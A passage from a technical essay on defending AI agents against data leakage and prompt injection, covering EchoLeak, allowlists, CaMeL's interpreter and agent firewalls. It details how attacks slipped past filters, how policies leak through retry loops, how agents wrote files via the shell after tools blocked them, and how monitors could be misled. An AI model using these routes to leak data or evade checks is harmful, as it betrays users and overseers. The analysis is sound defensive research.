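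The check is weak because it runs inside the job, using software that the project chose, even though the group's owner sets the requirement. By contrast, the sender of a message through a cross-domain guard doesn't supply the guard. Kairos avoids the weakness by running on the host, outside the agent's environment. For jobs that run without a sandbox, GitLab suggests a similar approach, either a firewall on the runner's host or an equivalent network rule. The firewall would stay in force whether or not the sandbox started, as long as the project didn't also control it.

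### EchoLeak: a request to a permitted address

Even a filter that fails closed only enforces the list it has. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, got data past a working allowlist. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information, and at the level of design it went as follows:

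1. An outsider sent the employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program fetched the image in order to display the answer, and the request carried the data out.

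Copilot couldn't send email by itself. The leak went through the user's client, which made the request when it displayed Copilot's answer, without the employee having to click on anything.

Microsoft defended Copilot with a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that listed the sites from which an answer could load images. The attack got past the classifier through its wording and past the link filter by using a form of link that the filter didn't detect.

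The browser policy denied connections by destination and worked as intended, blocking a request sent directly to the attacker's server. But its list of allowed destinations included a Microsoft service that would fetch another address on request. The employee's browser made a permitted connection to that service, which then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the data.

A filter that judged actions by their type would not have flagged the answer either. Dongol (2026) points out in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* that the leak used a kind of image that the assistant already places in its answers. The problem was the text inside the image's address. A content check might have caught it by searching the address for material from the employee's files, though an attacker could have told Copilot to disguise the material first.

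Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything.

Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which GCVE (2025) reproduces under the number CVE-2025-32711. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, rated it 7.5, or high. Both ratings assume that an attacker can work remotely, without an account and without any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. They differ partly over scope, which changes when a flaw in one component harms resources under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that Copilot's leak had crossed a boundary between authorities, but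 NIST disagreed. With a cross-domain guard, the existence of that boundary is not in dispute.

No exploitation is known. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of any. That is reassuring, but the service runs on Microsoft's machines, so outsiders depend heavily on what Microsoft could find in its own logs.

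Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection took data from a production system. This claim seems a little strong. As far as anyone knows, only the researchers used EchoLeak, and *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, the user has to click a link that contains the data. Willison argues more generally that a system is in danger whenever it combines private data, text from outsiders and some way to send data out. An allowlist is meant to remove the last of these, but Copilot's left one way to send data out.

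### One web domain, many recipients

The network on the far side of a guard is known and under one authority. Whoever writes the policy for position reports can decide how precisely the ally may know a ship's location, because they know who the ally is and what its people are cleared to see. Someone writing an allowlist can tell from a web domain who operates the site, but can tell much less about who will receive what an agent sends there.

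Many web domains host content from unrelated users, and a filter that reads only the domain can't tell a company's own code from an attacker's public page on the same site. Docker warns that a rule permitting github.com also permits anything users have put there, which an agent could use as a channel for carrying data out. GitLab's short default list has the same weakness for customers who use gitlab.com. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* notes that flows on an installation with several customers can reach public material outside their own group. GitLab also says there that sandboxing, together with limits on scope and tools, breaks up Willison's dangerous combination. This holds only if data can't leave through the destinations still allowed, which on a shared site depends on what the agent's account may write.

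Other destinations pass requests on. The service in the Copilot leak did this as a normal function, while the package proxy at OpenAI did it after agents had exploited flaws in it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's case that an agent gains the connections of any permitted service it can take over. InfoQ (2026) similarly treats approved services as part of what an agent can attack. EchoLeak shows that a takeover isn't always necessary, because the Microsoft service would already fetch an address chosen by somebody else.

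The chokepoint drawing should therefore also show what the permitted destinations connect to. A company can trace all of those connections for a few internal services, but generally not for a public website, because the site's operator may connect it to anything without telling the company.

A request may also go to a different domain from the one it visibly names. Docker mentions domain fronting, in which the visible part of an encrypted request names a permitted domain and the encrypted part names another. If one hosting company serves both domains, it may deliver the request to the hidden one.

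An ally could also forward a position report, and the guard can't control what happens on the ally's network. But the two governments can agree beforehand on who may see the reports, and the person who approves the release can consider the ally's record. The company has no such agreement with everyone who rents storage at Amazon.

### Why a leaky list is still worth having

Allowlists are still useful. Without one, an injected instruction can send data to any server on the internet, including one the attacker has rented cheaply. An allowlist forces the attacker to find a permitted service that stores or forwards data, and then get the agent to use it correctly. EchoLeak needed that extra step because the browser policy had blocked sending data directly to the attacker's server.

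NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* accordingly makes control of outgoing connections mandatory. NVIDIA claims that blocking arbitrary sites prevents an agent from sending data out unless the attacker has an additional exploit, which is about right on this evidence. It recommends a tightly limited list of allowed destinations, with a person deciding on each connection the list doesn't cover. It also recommends that the organisation maintain a list of prohibited destinations that users can't override, and that the sandbox send DNS lookups only to designated servers.

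Default denial takes up people's attention. NVIDIA's security team warns that users who receive many approval requests get into the habit of granting them without reading them. Yet it also recommends a separate approval for each connection outside the permitted list, because an attacker could reuse a standing approval. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but they work together only if the list already covers nearly everything the agent normally does, which creates pressure to lengthen it.

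The list's length matters less than what the permitted services can do. Four services that relay requests could be riskier than 50 that only return fixed pages. A better list would restrict the requests allowed to each destination as well as the destinations themselves. For package servers, GitLab recommends blocking the functions that an ordinary download never uses and letting the server contact only the registries it needs.

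### Narrowing the purchasing agent's list

Suppose the purchasing agent uses a supplier's website, which has a catalogue and an order form, and a cloud storage service, which holds technical drawings. A list of permitted web domains would allow everything on both sites. The company could add rules about the request's method (whether it asks for a page or submits data), the path (the part of the address after the domain), and the account.

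| Added rule | Leak it prevents | Leak that remains | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: requests for pages only | Submitting the budget through a web form | Putting "45" in the address of a requested page | Place an order on the website |
| Path: exact addresses from a list | Writing its own text into an address | Signalling through the choice of page | Search the catalogue, or find a page that has moved |
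| Account: the company's own storage account only | Saving the budget in an attacker's account | Saving it in a company folder shared with the supplier | Open drawings in the supplier's account |

Restricting which HTTP methods the agent can use mainly prevents large transfers and unwanted actions, such as a mistaken order for 20,000 valves. The agent can still leak data by writing it into the address of a page it requests, as in the Copilot leak.

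Allowing only exact paths is much stricter, because the agent can then only choose from addresses that somebody else has written. The agent could no longer put a whole email in an address, but a little information can still get out. If the list has 32 catalogue pages, a prompt injection could assign one page to each whole-dollar price from $30 to $61, and a single request would reveal the ceiling to the supplier. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to enforce such a rule, because encryption hides the path. It then handles passwords as well as addresses, and the company must trust more software.

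Reddy and Gujral suggest a related measure for images, in which a proxy would fetch an image only if its address carried a valid, unexpired signature. The signature is a code that software can compute only with a secret key, so changing the address invalidates it. Their table of defences marks this measure as theoretically effective against the relay, but they ran no experiments. The benefit also depends on which addresses the application signs. If it signed every image address the model produced, addresses containing leaked data would get valid signatures too.

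Limiting the account deals with shared services, which a list of web domains handles badly. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* says that flows run under a composite identity to limit their access. Issuing the purchasing agent credentials for only the company's storage isn't enough, because a prompt injection could supply the attacker's credentials. The proxy would have to refuse those credentials, as well as uploads that require none.

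These restrictions will sometimes block useful work. GitLab's development request *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* proposes resolving one such conflict by having sandboxed flows skip the external tool servers that a project has configured. The job can then finish without a series of errors, but it won't have those tools.

The company can recover some of the lost usefulness by moving particular actions out of the web browser. If the agent can't submit the supplier's order form, it could give a part number, quantity and price to an ordering tool, and the company could check each value before its own software filled in the form. Drawings are harder to handle because a new supplier may keep them at an unfamiliar address. Someone would have to approve the address or copy the files across, doing part of the work the company wanted the agent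 to do.

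## Small trusted code: CaMeL's interpreter

Each refinement of the purchasing agent's allowlist would add software, and a fault in that software could let an attacker past the list. Guard builders limit this risk by keeping the trusted code small, so that faults in the rest of the system don't let a message out.

A small program usually has fewer faults because there is less of it, and people may be able to check all of it. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible paths, and testers can run every one. A program with 40 has about a trillion, so testers have to choose a sample, and an attacker can search the rest. This is why Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough for complete analysis. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites seL4, a real operating-system kernel, as evidence that software can meet this standard.

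A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two language models but leaves the decision about each tool call to ordinary code.

### One model plans, another reads

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which extends the design, describe three main parts:

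- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results. It never sees the results.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and returns a value in a form the program specifies, such as a number or an address. It has no tools.
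- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the planner's program, makes the tool calls and passes text to the quarantined model.

Willison proposed the division between the two models in 2023. A prompt injection can't add a tool call, because the only model that reads the injection can't make one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It means the choice and order of tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

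An attacker might still corrupt the data in a call that the program was always going to make. CaMeL therefore attaches a provenance label to every value. The label records the value's sources and its readers, meaning the people who may receive it. When a program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

Sources(*z*) = Sources(*x*) ∪ Sources(*y*)

Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*)

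The new value keeps the sources of both inputs, but only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the call's arguments and labels and then allows or refuses the call. For example, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source, which it can check without interpreting any text.

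### The purchasing agent's program

Suppose an employee asks the agent to get the supplier's latest quote and offer $38 a valve if the quote is above the ceiling in the head of purchasing's email. The planner might write a five-step program.

| Step | Result | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the supplier's latest email | The email's text | Supplier | Company and supplier |
| 2. Have the quarantined model find the price | 52 | Supplier | Company and supplier |
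| 3. Fetch the internal email and have the quarantined model find the ceiling | 45 | Head of purchasing | Company only |
| 4. Look up the supplier in the company directory | A sales address | Company directory | Company and supplier |
| 5. If the price is above the ceiling, send the offer to that address | The interpreter refuses the call | | |

The supplier's email might contain the white-on-white request for the budget correspondence. The quarantined model reads it in step 2 but can only return a number, so at worst it returns a false price. The planner has already written the program, which has no step for attaching anything.

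CaMeL refuses to send the offer in step 5 because receiving it would tell the supplier that the ceiling is below $52. The offer contains only the $38 that the employee typed, but the agent sends it only if the quote exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling's label therefore covers the decision to send the offer as well as the ceiling itself, and the label does not list the supplier as a reader. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL blocking a message of this kind, where a condition on a confidential value decides whether to send it.

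The employee could instead tell the agent to offer $38 regardless of the quote. The new program wouldn't need the ceiling, and the policy would permit the email because its text came from the user and its address from the directory.

CaMeL would also refuse the call if the program took the address from the supplier's email. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a short program finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Anyone in the channel could have supplied a false address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message. CaMeL would refuse the call even if the supplier really had changed its address, and an employee would have to confirm the new one.

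### How restrictive labels spread

Suppose the company wants a more persuasive letter and has the quarantined model write it from the emails from the supplier and the head of purchasing. The letter gets the narrower of the two emails' sets of permitted readers, so the interpreter won't send it to the supplier. Kairos might release the letter that mentions the mid-forties, but this rule blocks it.

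It also catches every harmless letter written from the same two emails, because the interpreter doesn't examine what the letter reveals. As the agent combines more values, the results tend to take the most restrictive label among them, and after a few steps the agent may have nothing left that it can send. A guard on a secret network also starts with everything secret, but it has rules for deciding what to release.

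An agent needs such rules too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes "typed releases" for the related problem of untrusted data. Trusted code checks a narrow value and approves it for one field only. For example, a log from a failed software test may supply the path of the file that failed, but the log can't be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved.

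The company could use the same technique for confidential data. A function could take the ceiling and the supplier's quote and return one of four permitted offers, which trusted code could then label as safe to send to the supplier. Someone would have to decide how much the choice among four offers is allowed to reveal about the ceiling, as the navy did when it rounded a ship's position. The persuasive prose would have to be written without access to the ceiling.

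*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that labels can also be lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example through a summary. If an employee reads the agent's summary of the supplier's email and pastes a sentence from it into the next request, the supplier's words are then treated as the user's.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks fall into four simulated settings. Forty are set in an office with mail, a calendar and files, 21 in workplace chat, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used also has 35 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every goal in its setting gives 949 attack cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, one of which contains an instruction to send a malicious link to somebody else.

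*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in its developers' evaluation. Other teams later measured much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run with an adapted copy of the released software, and Nikolaou and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to run the tasks without attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
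|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 38.0% (undefended agent: 82.7%) | 0.2% |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (50.5%) | Not tested |

CaMeL protects consistently across these tests, but its usefulness varies. Much of that variation probably comes from the policies. Hempel and colleagues tested with the policies on, and Garby and colleagues found that switching them on halves CaMeL's task success in the banking setting. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, CaMeL blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks with no attacker present. Another 22 failed because the planner's program didn't do what the user had asked, which a stronger planner might fix.

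An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to unpack output it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the separation without any policies. They divided each setting's tools among several agents under a coordinating agent and ran all 949 attack cases on five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

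These figures are less informative about the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in a large public competition adaptive attackers found attacks that worked against every frontier model tested. The benchmark also favours CaMeL somewhat, because the attacks try to make the agent take an extra action, which a fixed program prevents. Only the policies could stop an attacker who just wanted to change a price.

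CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured GPT-4o's token use on AgentDojo and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL, the largest increase among the defences compared.

### What has to be trusted

The interpreter is the centre of the trusted code, but the protection depends on more than that:

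- The interpreter, and the software that starts it, must attach, combine and check labels correctly.
- The rules that give each tool's output its first label must be right. Someone has to decide, for example, that an outsider's email is untrusted and that a calendar entry's readers are the people invited.
- Each tool's policy must cover everything dangerous that the tool can do.
- The user's request and the tool descriptions must be free of hostile text, because the planner treats them as instructions.

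The company also relies on the host computer and on the tools doing what their descriptions say. It relies less on the planner. A bad program from the planner may ruin the task, but each tool call still has to pass a policy.

CaMeL's developers kept the interpreter manageable by restricting the language. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the planner can't define its own functions. The paper proposes an alternative, TACIT, in which the agent writes in full Scala and the standard Scala compiler checks the program before it runs. This gives the agent more freedom, but the trusted code then includes a general-purpose compiler. That compiler is presumably far larger than CaMeL's interpreter, though many more people have used and examined it.

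Even a small interpreter can have faults, and Garby and colleagues found one in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. In the purchasing agent example, suppose a program starts with two public flags, A and B, both true. It sets A to false if the ceiling is at least $45, then sets B to false if A is still true. When the ceiling is $45 or more, A becomes false and the program skips the line that would change B. CaMeL tightens a flag's label only when a line changes the flag, so B stays public. But B is true exactly when the ceiling is at least $45, and CaMeL lets the program use B to decide whether to write to the supplier.

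They also found that information can leak through the code around the interpreter. An ordinary Python loop restarts the agent's program after a failure, and the interpreter doesn't track information that passes through the loop. Whether a policy refuses a call can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. If the secret is one of 32 possible ceilings, five answers are enough to identify it.

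An outsider would struggle to exploit either fault, because the planner writes the program without reading the outsider's text. But both faults would matter to someone deciding whether to certify the system. The retry loop also shows how easily software outside the supposed boundary becomes part of the trusted code. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has machine-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

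### Counting the policies

Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools with side effects, and 46 tools without side effects whose output needs labels. That makes 74 sets of rules, about one for each tool. Most are short enough for one person to check in a few minutes. The interpreter stays the same size when a company adds a tool, but the rules grow roughly in proportion to the number of tools. A company with 500 tools would maintain about 500 sets of rules, and a change to any tool could make its rules wrong.

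*The Same Zero* (2026) describes an error of this kind in a different filter, which checked a call's destination by looking for fields named "recipient", "to", "account", "target" or "email". AgentDojo's mail tool names its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", none of which was on the list. The filter could therefore miss the address a secret was being sent to even if its code worked perfectly.

Denial by default is a good remedy here. Santos-Grueiro's system refuses any call containing a field that the policy hasn't classified, so it would have stopped the email because of the unlisted "bcc" field. The system had no observed authorization failures in 400 test runs with coding agents, though only 231 of those runs completed their task safely. Its trusted parts include the policy, the provenance tracking, the code that validates releases and the host's software, which is still a long list,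 although each part has a narrow function.

Correct policies can also permit a bad action, because they check where a value came from and who may receive it, not whether the value is right. Arunkumar and colleagues describe an agent that reports that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left. The call has an acceptable origin and uses a permitted tool, but the number is wrong. CaMeL would allow a mistyped order for 20,000 valves for the same reason.

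CaMeL's policies also can't easily express rules about a whole task, because each policy runs at a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the planner's program before it starts, and can require that an approval always precede a drastic action. In a simulated security office, it caught seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules they expected CaMeL to miss, so the result demonstrates what their system can do but isn't a fair comparison. Enforcing such rules also requires trusting the checker and the code that translates programs into a form it can use.

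### Instructions passed between agents

CaMeL trusts the user's request, and when one agent gives another a task, CaMeL treats the first agent as the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One could read a database, another could send notifications, and a coordinator could call both. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.

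In the database, the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and coordinator both treated the text as data, and neither changed its program. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the 949-case test worked this way.

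The researchers fixed the problem by setting up two channels between agents. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that depends on a tool's output from entering it. The other carries values with their labels, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded, though the fix still has the interpreter's fault with skipped lines.

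The same problem could occur without an attacker. If the purchasing agent asked a finance agent to "approve the terms below" and pasted in the supplier's letter, the finance agent would receive the supplier's words with the authority of a colleague's request.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL has to choose its possible actions before it reads anything beyond the user's request. This works for a request such as finding a price and comparing it with a figure, but not for a request to follow the supplier's ordering guide, because the guide determines the steps and the planner can't see it. If the supplier answers that the valve is discontinued and suggests three replacements, an ordinary agent can look them up, but CaMeL's program can do so only if it already includes steps for that answer.

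Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from finalizing the program too early. Some of these failures were hard to notice. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator carried on because its program had no step for checking. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced task success on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planners seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

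A planner can write more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. Their programs had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, many for situations that never arose, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on average in AgentDojo programs. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models working without the restriction. That is better than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen, but too low for most work.

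More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The program already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The attack steered the agent into a branch that the planner had written for real notices, without adding any new instruction. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, but they doubt that policies would help much, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

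In a negotiation, the other side is supposed to influence which branch the agent takes. If the purchasing agent's program raises its offer by $1 after each refusal and stops at $45, the supplier can find the ceiling by refusing until the offers stop rising. CaMeL's labels would block this program because its stopping point depends on the ceiling. The company could give the agent a fixed schedule of offers instead, but then the agent would do little of the bargaining itself.

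FIDES, a related system by Costa and others, has its planner choose one action at a time without seeing the contents of tool results. The planner doesn't have to write the whole program in advance, but Foerster and colleagues think FIDES has the same basic difficulty as CaMeL when untrusted text specifies the steps.

### An audit of checks outside the model

Li and colleagues applied Anderson's three conditions to a range of agent defences in October 2026. Their title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, because a typical coding agent runs with all of its user's authority. They rated kinds of defence rather than particular products, as this selection shows.

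| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's instructions | No | No | No |
| Training a model to rank some instructions above others | Partly | No | No |
| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Label tracking with separate models, as in CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in the agent's instructions fail because they reach the model in the same stream as the untrusted text. The model may ignore them, an injection may override them, and nobody can verify in advance what the model will do. The partial mark for CaMeL's type of defence seems fair given the faults Garby and colleagues found. The full marks for a sandbox are generous for actual installations. GitLab's job could still run if the sandbox was missing, and OpenAI's containers had a way out through the package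 proxy.

The researchers also ran experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same OpenAI model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of what the model chose. In others, the model chose its own actions, with five runs for each setting.

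One experiment tested whether an agent could write a file outside its permitted directory. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even in its most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same location. With the real model in control and no hostile instructions, the agent completed its task by writing the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Network access had the same gap, since the web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination but shell commands didn't.

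A company using CaMeL would face a similar difficulty if it gave the planner a shell. The interpreter would check each command and its labels, but not what the resulting program did. The company would have to put a boundary around the whole process, as in Kairos, or do without the shell.

### A checking model still reads the agent's text

In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested two language models that judge other models' actions, Claude Code's permission monitor and Codex CLI's reviewer. They first made the checking model fail in five ways, such as returning an unreadable answer or dropping the connection. Both products failed closed, as a guard should, and blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

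The checkers also approved nearly all the harmless actions they reviewed. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The monitor refused the other because it misclassified work on a test file as irreversible destruction. The refusal message included a suggestion that the agent could try a different tool, which is a problem because another tool in the product may lack the same check.

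Each checker runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't simply decide to skip it. The weakness is that the checker has to judge an action from text the agent wrote. An agent under the influence of a prompt injection could add a reassuring comment to a command, or include a sentence addressed to the checker. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives the agent's justification for the action and tool output, which may contain an outsider's words directly. The reviewer's verdict goes into a file that the agent can write to.

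Li and colleagues therefore say that the checker is outside the agent but in the same trust domain. They didn't try to make a checker approve something harmful, so their experiment shows that the route exists but doesn't measure how often an attack through it would work. They also tested only one underlying model and particular product versions. The results with Kairos's oracle suggest that a checking model can be useful despite this exposure.

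CaMeL's policies don't have this weakness, because they depend on labels and other fixed properties, not wording. For the same reason, they can't distinguish a letter that reveals the ceiling from one that doesn't. A company could combine the two methods by having a checking model review only calls that the policies permit. A deceived checker could then fail to stop a bad call, but it couldn't release one that the labels forbid. CaMeL would still block the same harmless letters.

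## Replacing free text with fixed messages: firewalls between travel-planning agents

CaMeL can't tell a harmless letter from a revealing one. The guard for the navy's position reports avoids this problem by not accepting letters. The fields of a report are declared in advance, so the guard has a rule for each field and removes anything without a rule.

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tried to create a similar condition for agents that deal with other agents. They published a first design in February 2025 and a heavily revised one in June 2026.

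### An assistant and a travel agent

In the main example, an assistant plans a trip for its user. It can read the user's email, calendar, and medical and purchase records, and it can send email and change the calendar. A travel company's agent has a list of hotels, flights and activities. The two agents exchange messages until the assistant has a complete plan. Nobody can write the whole exchange in advance, because a hotel may turn out to be full, or the travel agent may need allergy information before it books a restaurant.

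The travel agent may also be dishonest. It might try to obtain private data, sell the user unnecessary extras, or get the assistant to cancel appointments. Its requests sound like part of the job. In one test, it asked for the user's prescriptions, supposedly so a diving school could check them, and an assistant running GPT-5 listed an antidepressant and two other medicines with their doses.

The researchers put one filter on the travel agent's messages and another on the user's records. They call both firewalls, but both work on content, so they are closer to guards.

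### Fixed fields for incoming messages

The Language Converter Firewall handles each message from the travel agent in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the message as a list of named fields with values.
2. Ordinary code compares the list with a schema. It deletes any field that the schema doesn't contain, and any value that has the wrong type or isn't among the permitted options.
3. The code replaces each remaining name with a placeholder, so that the assistant sees "hotel_1". When the assistant mentions hotel_1 in a reply, the code puts the real name back.

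The researchers give the example of a travel agent that offers a hotel in Berlin and adds two questions.

| In the travel agent's message | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| A four-star hotel at €145 a night, breakfast included | The same facts, in separate fields |
| The hotel's name | hotel_1 |
| Praise for the hotel's spa | Nothing |
| A request for the user's employer, to get a corporate discount | Nothing, because the schema has no such field |
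| A request for the user's usual travel budget | A field showing that the travel agent wants the budget confirmed |

This applies denial by default to incoming messages. It also works better against prompt injection than converting a file's format, which leaves the meaning of an injected instruction intact. A star rating between one and five cannot contain an instruction, and the placeholder removes any instruction hidden in a hotel's name.

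The model in the first step reads hostile text, so a prompt injection could take control of it. But the attacker would gain little, because the model could only choose other valid values, which the travel agent could have put in its message anyway. The protection therefore depends on the code, and the published pseudocode for the schema check is only 30 lines long. In the 2025 design, a model did the conversion alone, and the researchers acknowledged that it might be vulnerable.

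*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies a similar restriction inside a single agent. A model that reads untrusted text can pass whole numbers, yes-or-no values and a few other types, but not free text, to the model that chooses actions. The design also limits the length of lists, because an attacker might encode a sentence as a long series of numbers.

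A language model drafts the travel schema from sample conversations with honest travel agents. The schema lists the kinds of information they exchange and the values each kind can take, and uses text fields only for names that can't be listed in full. A person can then review the draft, which matters because one careless field, such as a general request for user details, would let the travel agent ask for almost anything. Even the budget field could do harm in the valve supplier's schema, where the supplier could use it to ask for the $45 ceiling.

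### Less detail in the user's records

The Data Abstraction Firewall stands between the user's records and the assistant. It is a language model that receives a record and a set of rules, and rewrites the record before the assistant sees it. For a family holiday, it changed the records like this:

| In the user's records | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Two parents aged 45 and 42, children aged 16 and 12 | Two adults, one teenager, one child |
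| A street address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| A budget of €8,000 for the trip | A budget of €8,000 for the trip |
| Medical checkups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| A passport number | Nothing |

Another model compares honest conversations with attacks and writes rules meant to permit what the honest travel agent needed and block what the attacker wanted.

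The result is much like the navy's rounding of a ship's position, but a guard checks the message on its way out, while this filter removes detail before the assistant sees it. The assistant's messages to the travel agent remain free text, and no software checks or changes them except to restore names. The user's privacy therefore depends on what the assistant was told. If it knows only "the Paris area", it can't give away the street.

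This protection does not cover information the assistant learns by another route. In a test with a house purchase, the firewall replaced the user's $450,000 budget with "mid-range budget". The assistant still told the property agent to look between $400,000 and $450,000, presumably because the user's own instructions had included the figure. The judge counted the test as a success because the assistant had refused a house at $485,000. For a buyer who hoped to bargain, revealing the budget would have been the same kind of leak as the valve ceiling.

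No code checks the model's rewriting, which can be wrong. In an insurance example, the user paid €95, €45 and €180 a month for three policies, a total of €320. The firewall hid the exact amount but replaced it with a false range of €100 to €200. The assistant asked for quotes in that range, and the model that judged the conversation gave the disclosure 9 out of 10 for appropriateness.

The design also assumes that the user's records contain no hostile text. The purchasing agent's mailbox doesn't meet that condition because it stores the supplier's emails. A prompt injection in one of them would reach the rewriting model directly.

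### Results on 864 attacks

The revised firewalls were tested on a benchmark by some of the same researchers, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*.

ConVerse has 12 invented users, four each for travel, property and insurance, and 864 attacks. Of the attacks, 611 try to extract private data and 253 try to cause an unwanted action. Most of the 253 push extras or expensive options, and the rest try to get existing plans cancelled or harmful emails sent in the user's name. A language model judges each conversation against a prepared description of what the attacker wanted.

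The table gives percentages across all three subjects. The last column shows how much of the required plan the assistant completed during a privacy attack.

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeed: without / with firewalls | Action attacks that succeed: without / with | Plan completed: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9 / 16.8 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 96.3 / 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9 / 10.2 | 23.9 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 92.9 |
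| GPT-5 | 84.7 / 10.2 | 60.4 / 3.4 | 96.6 / 91.5 |

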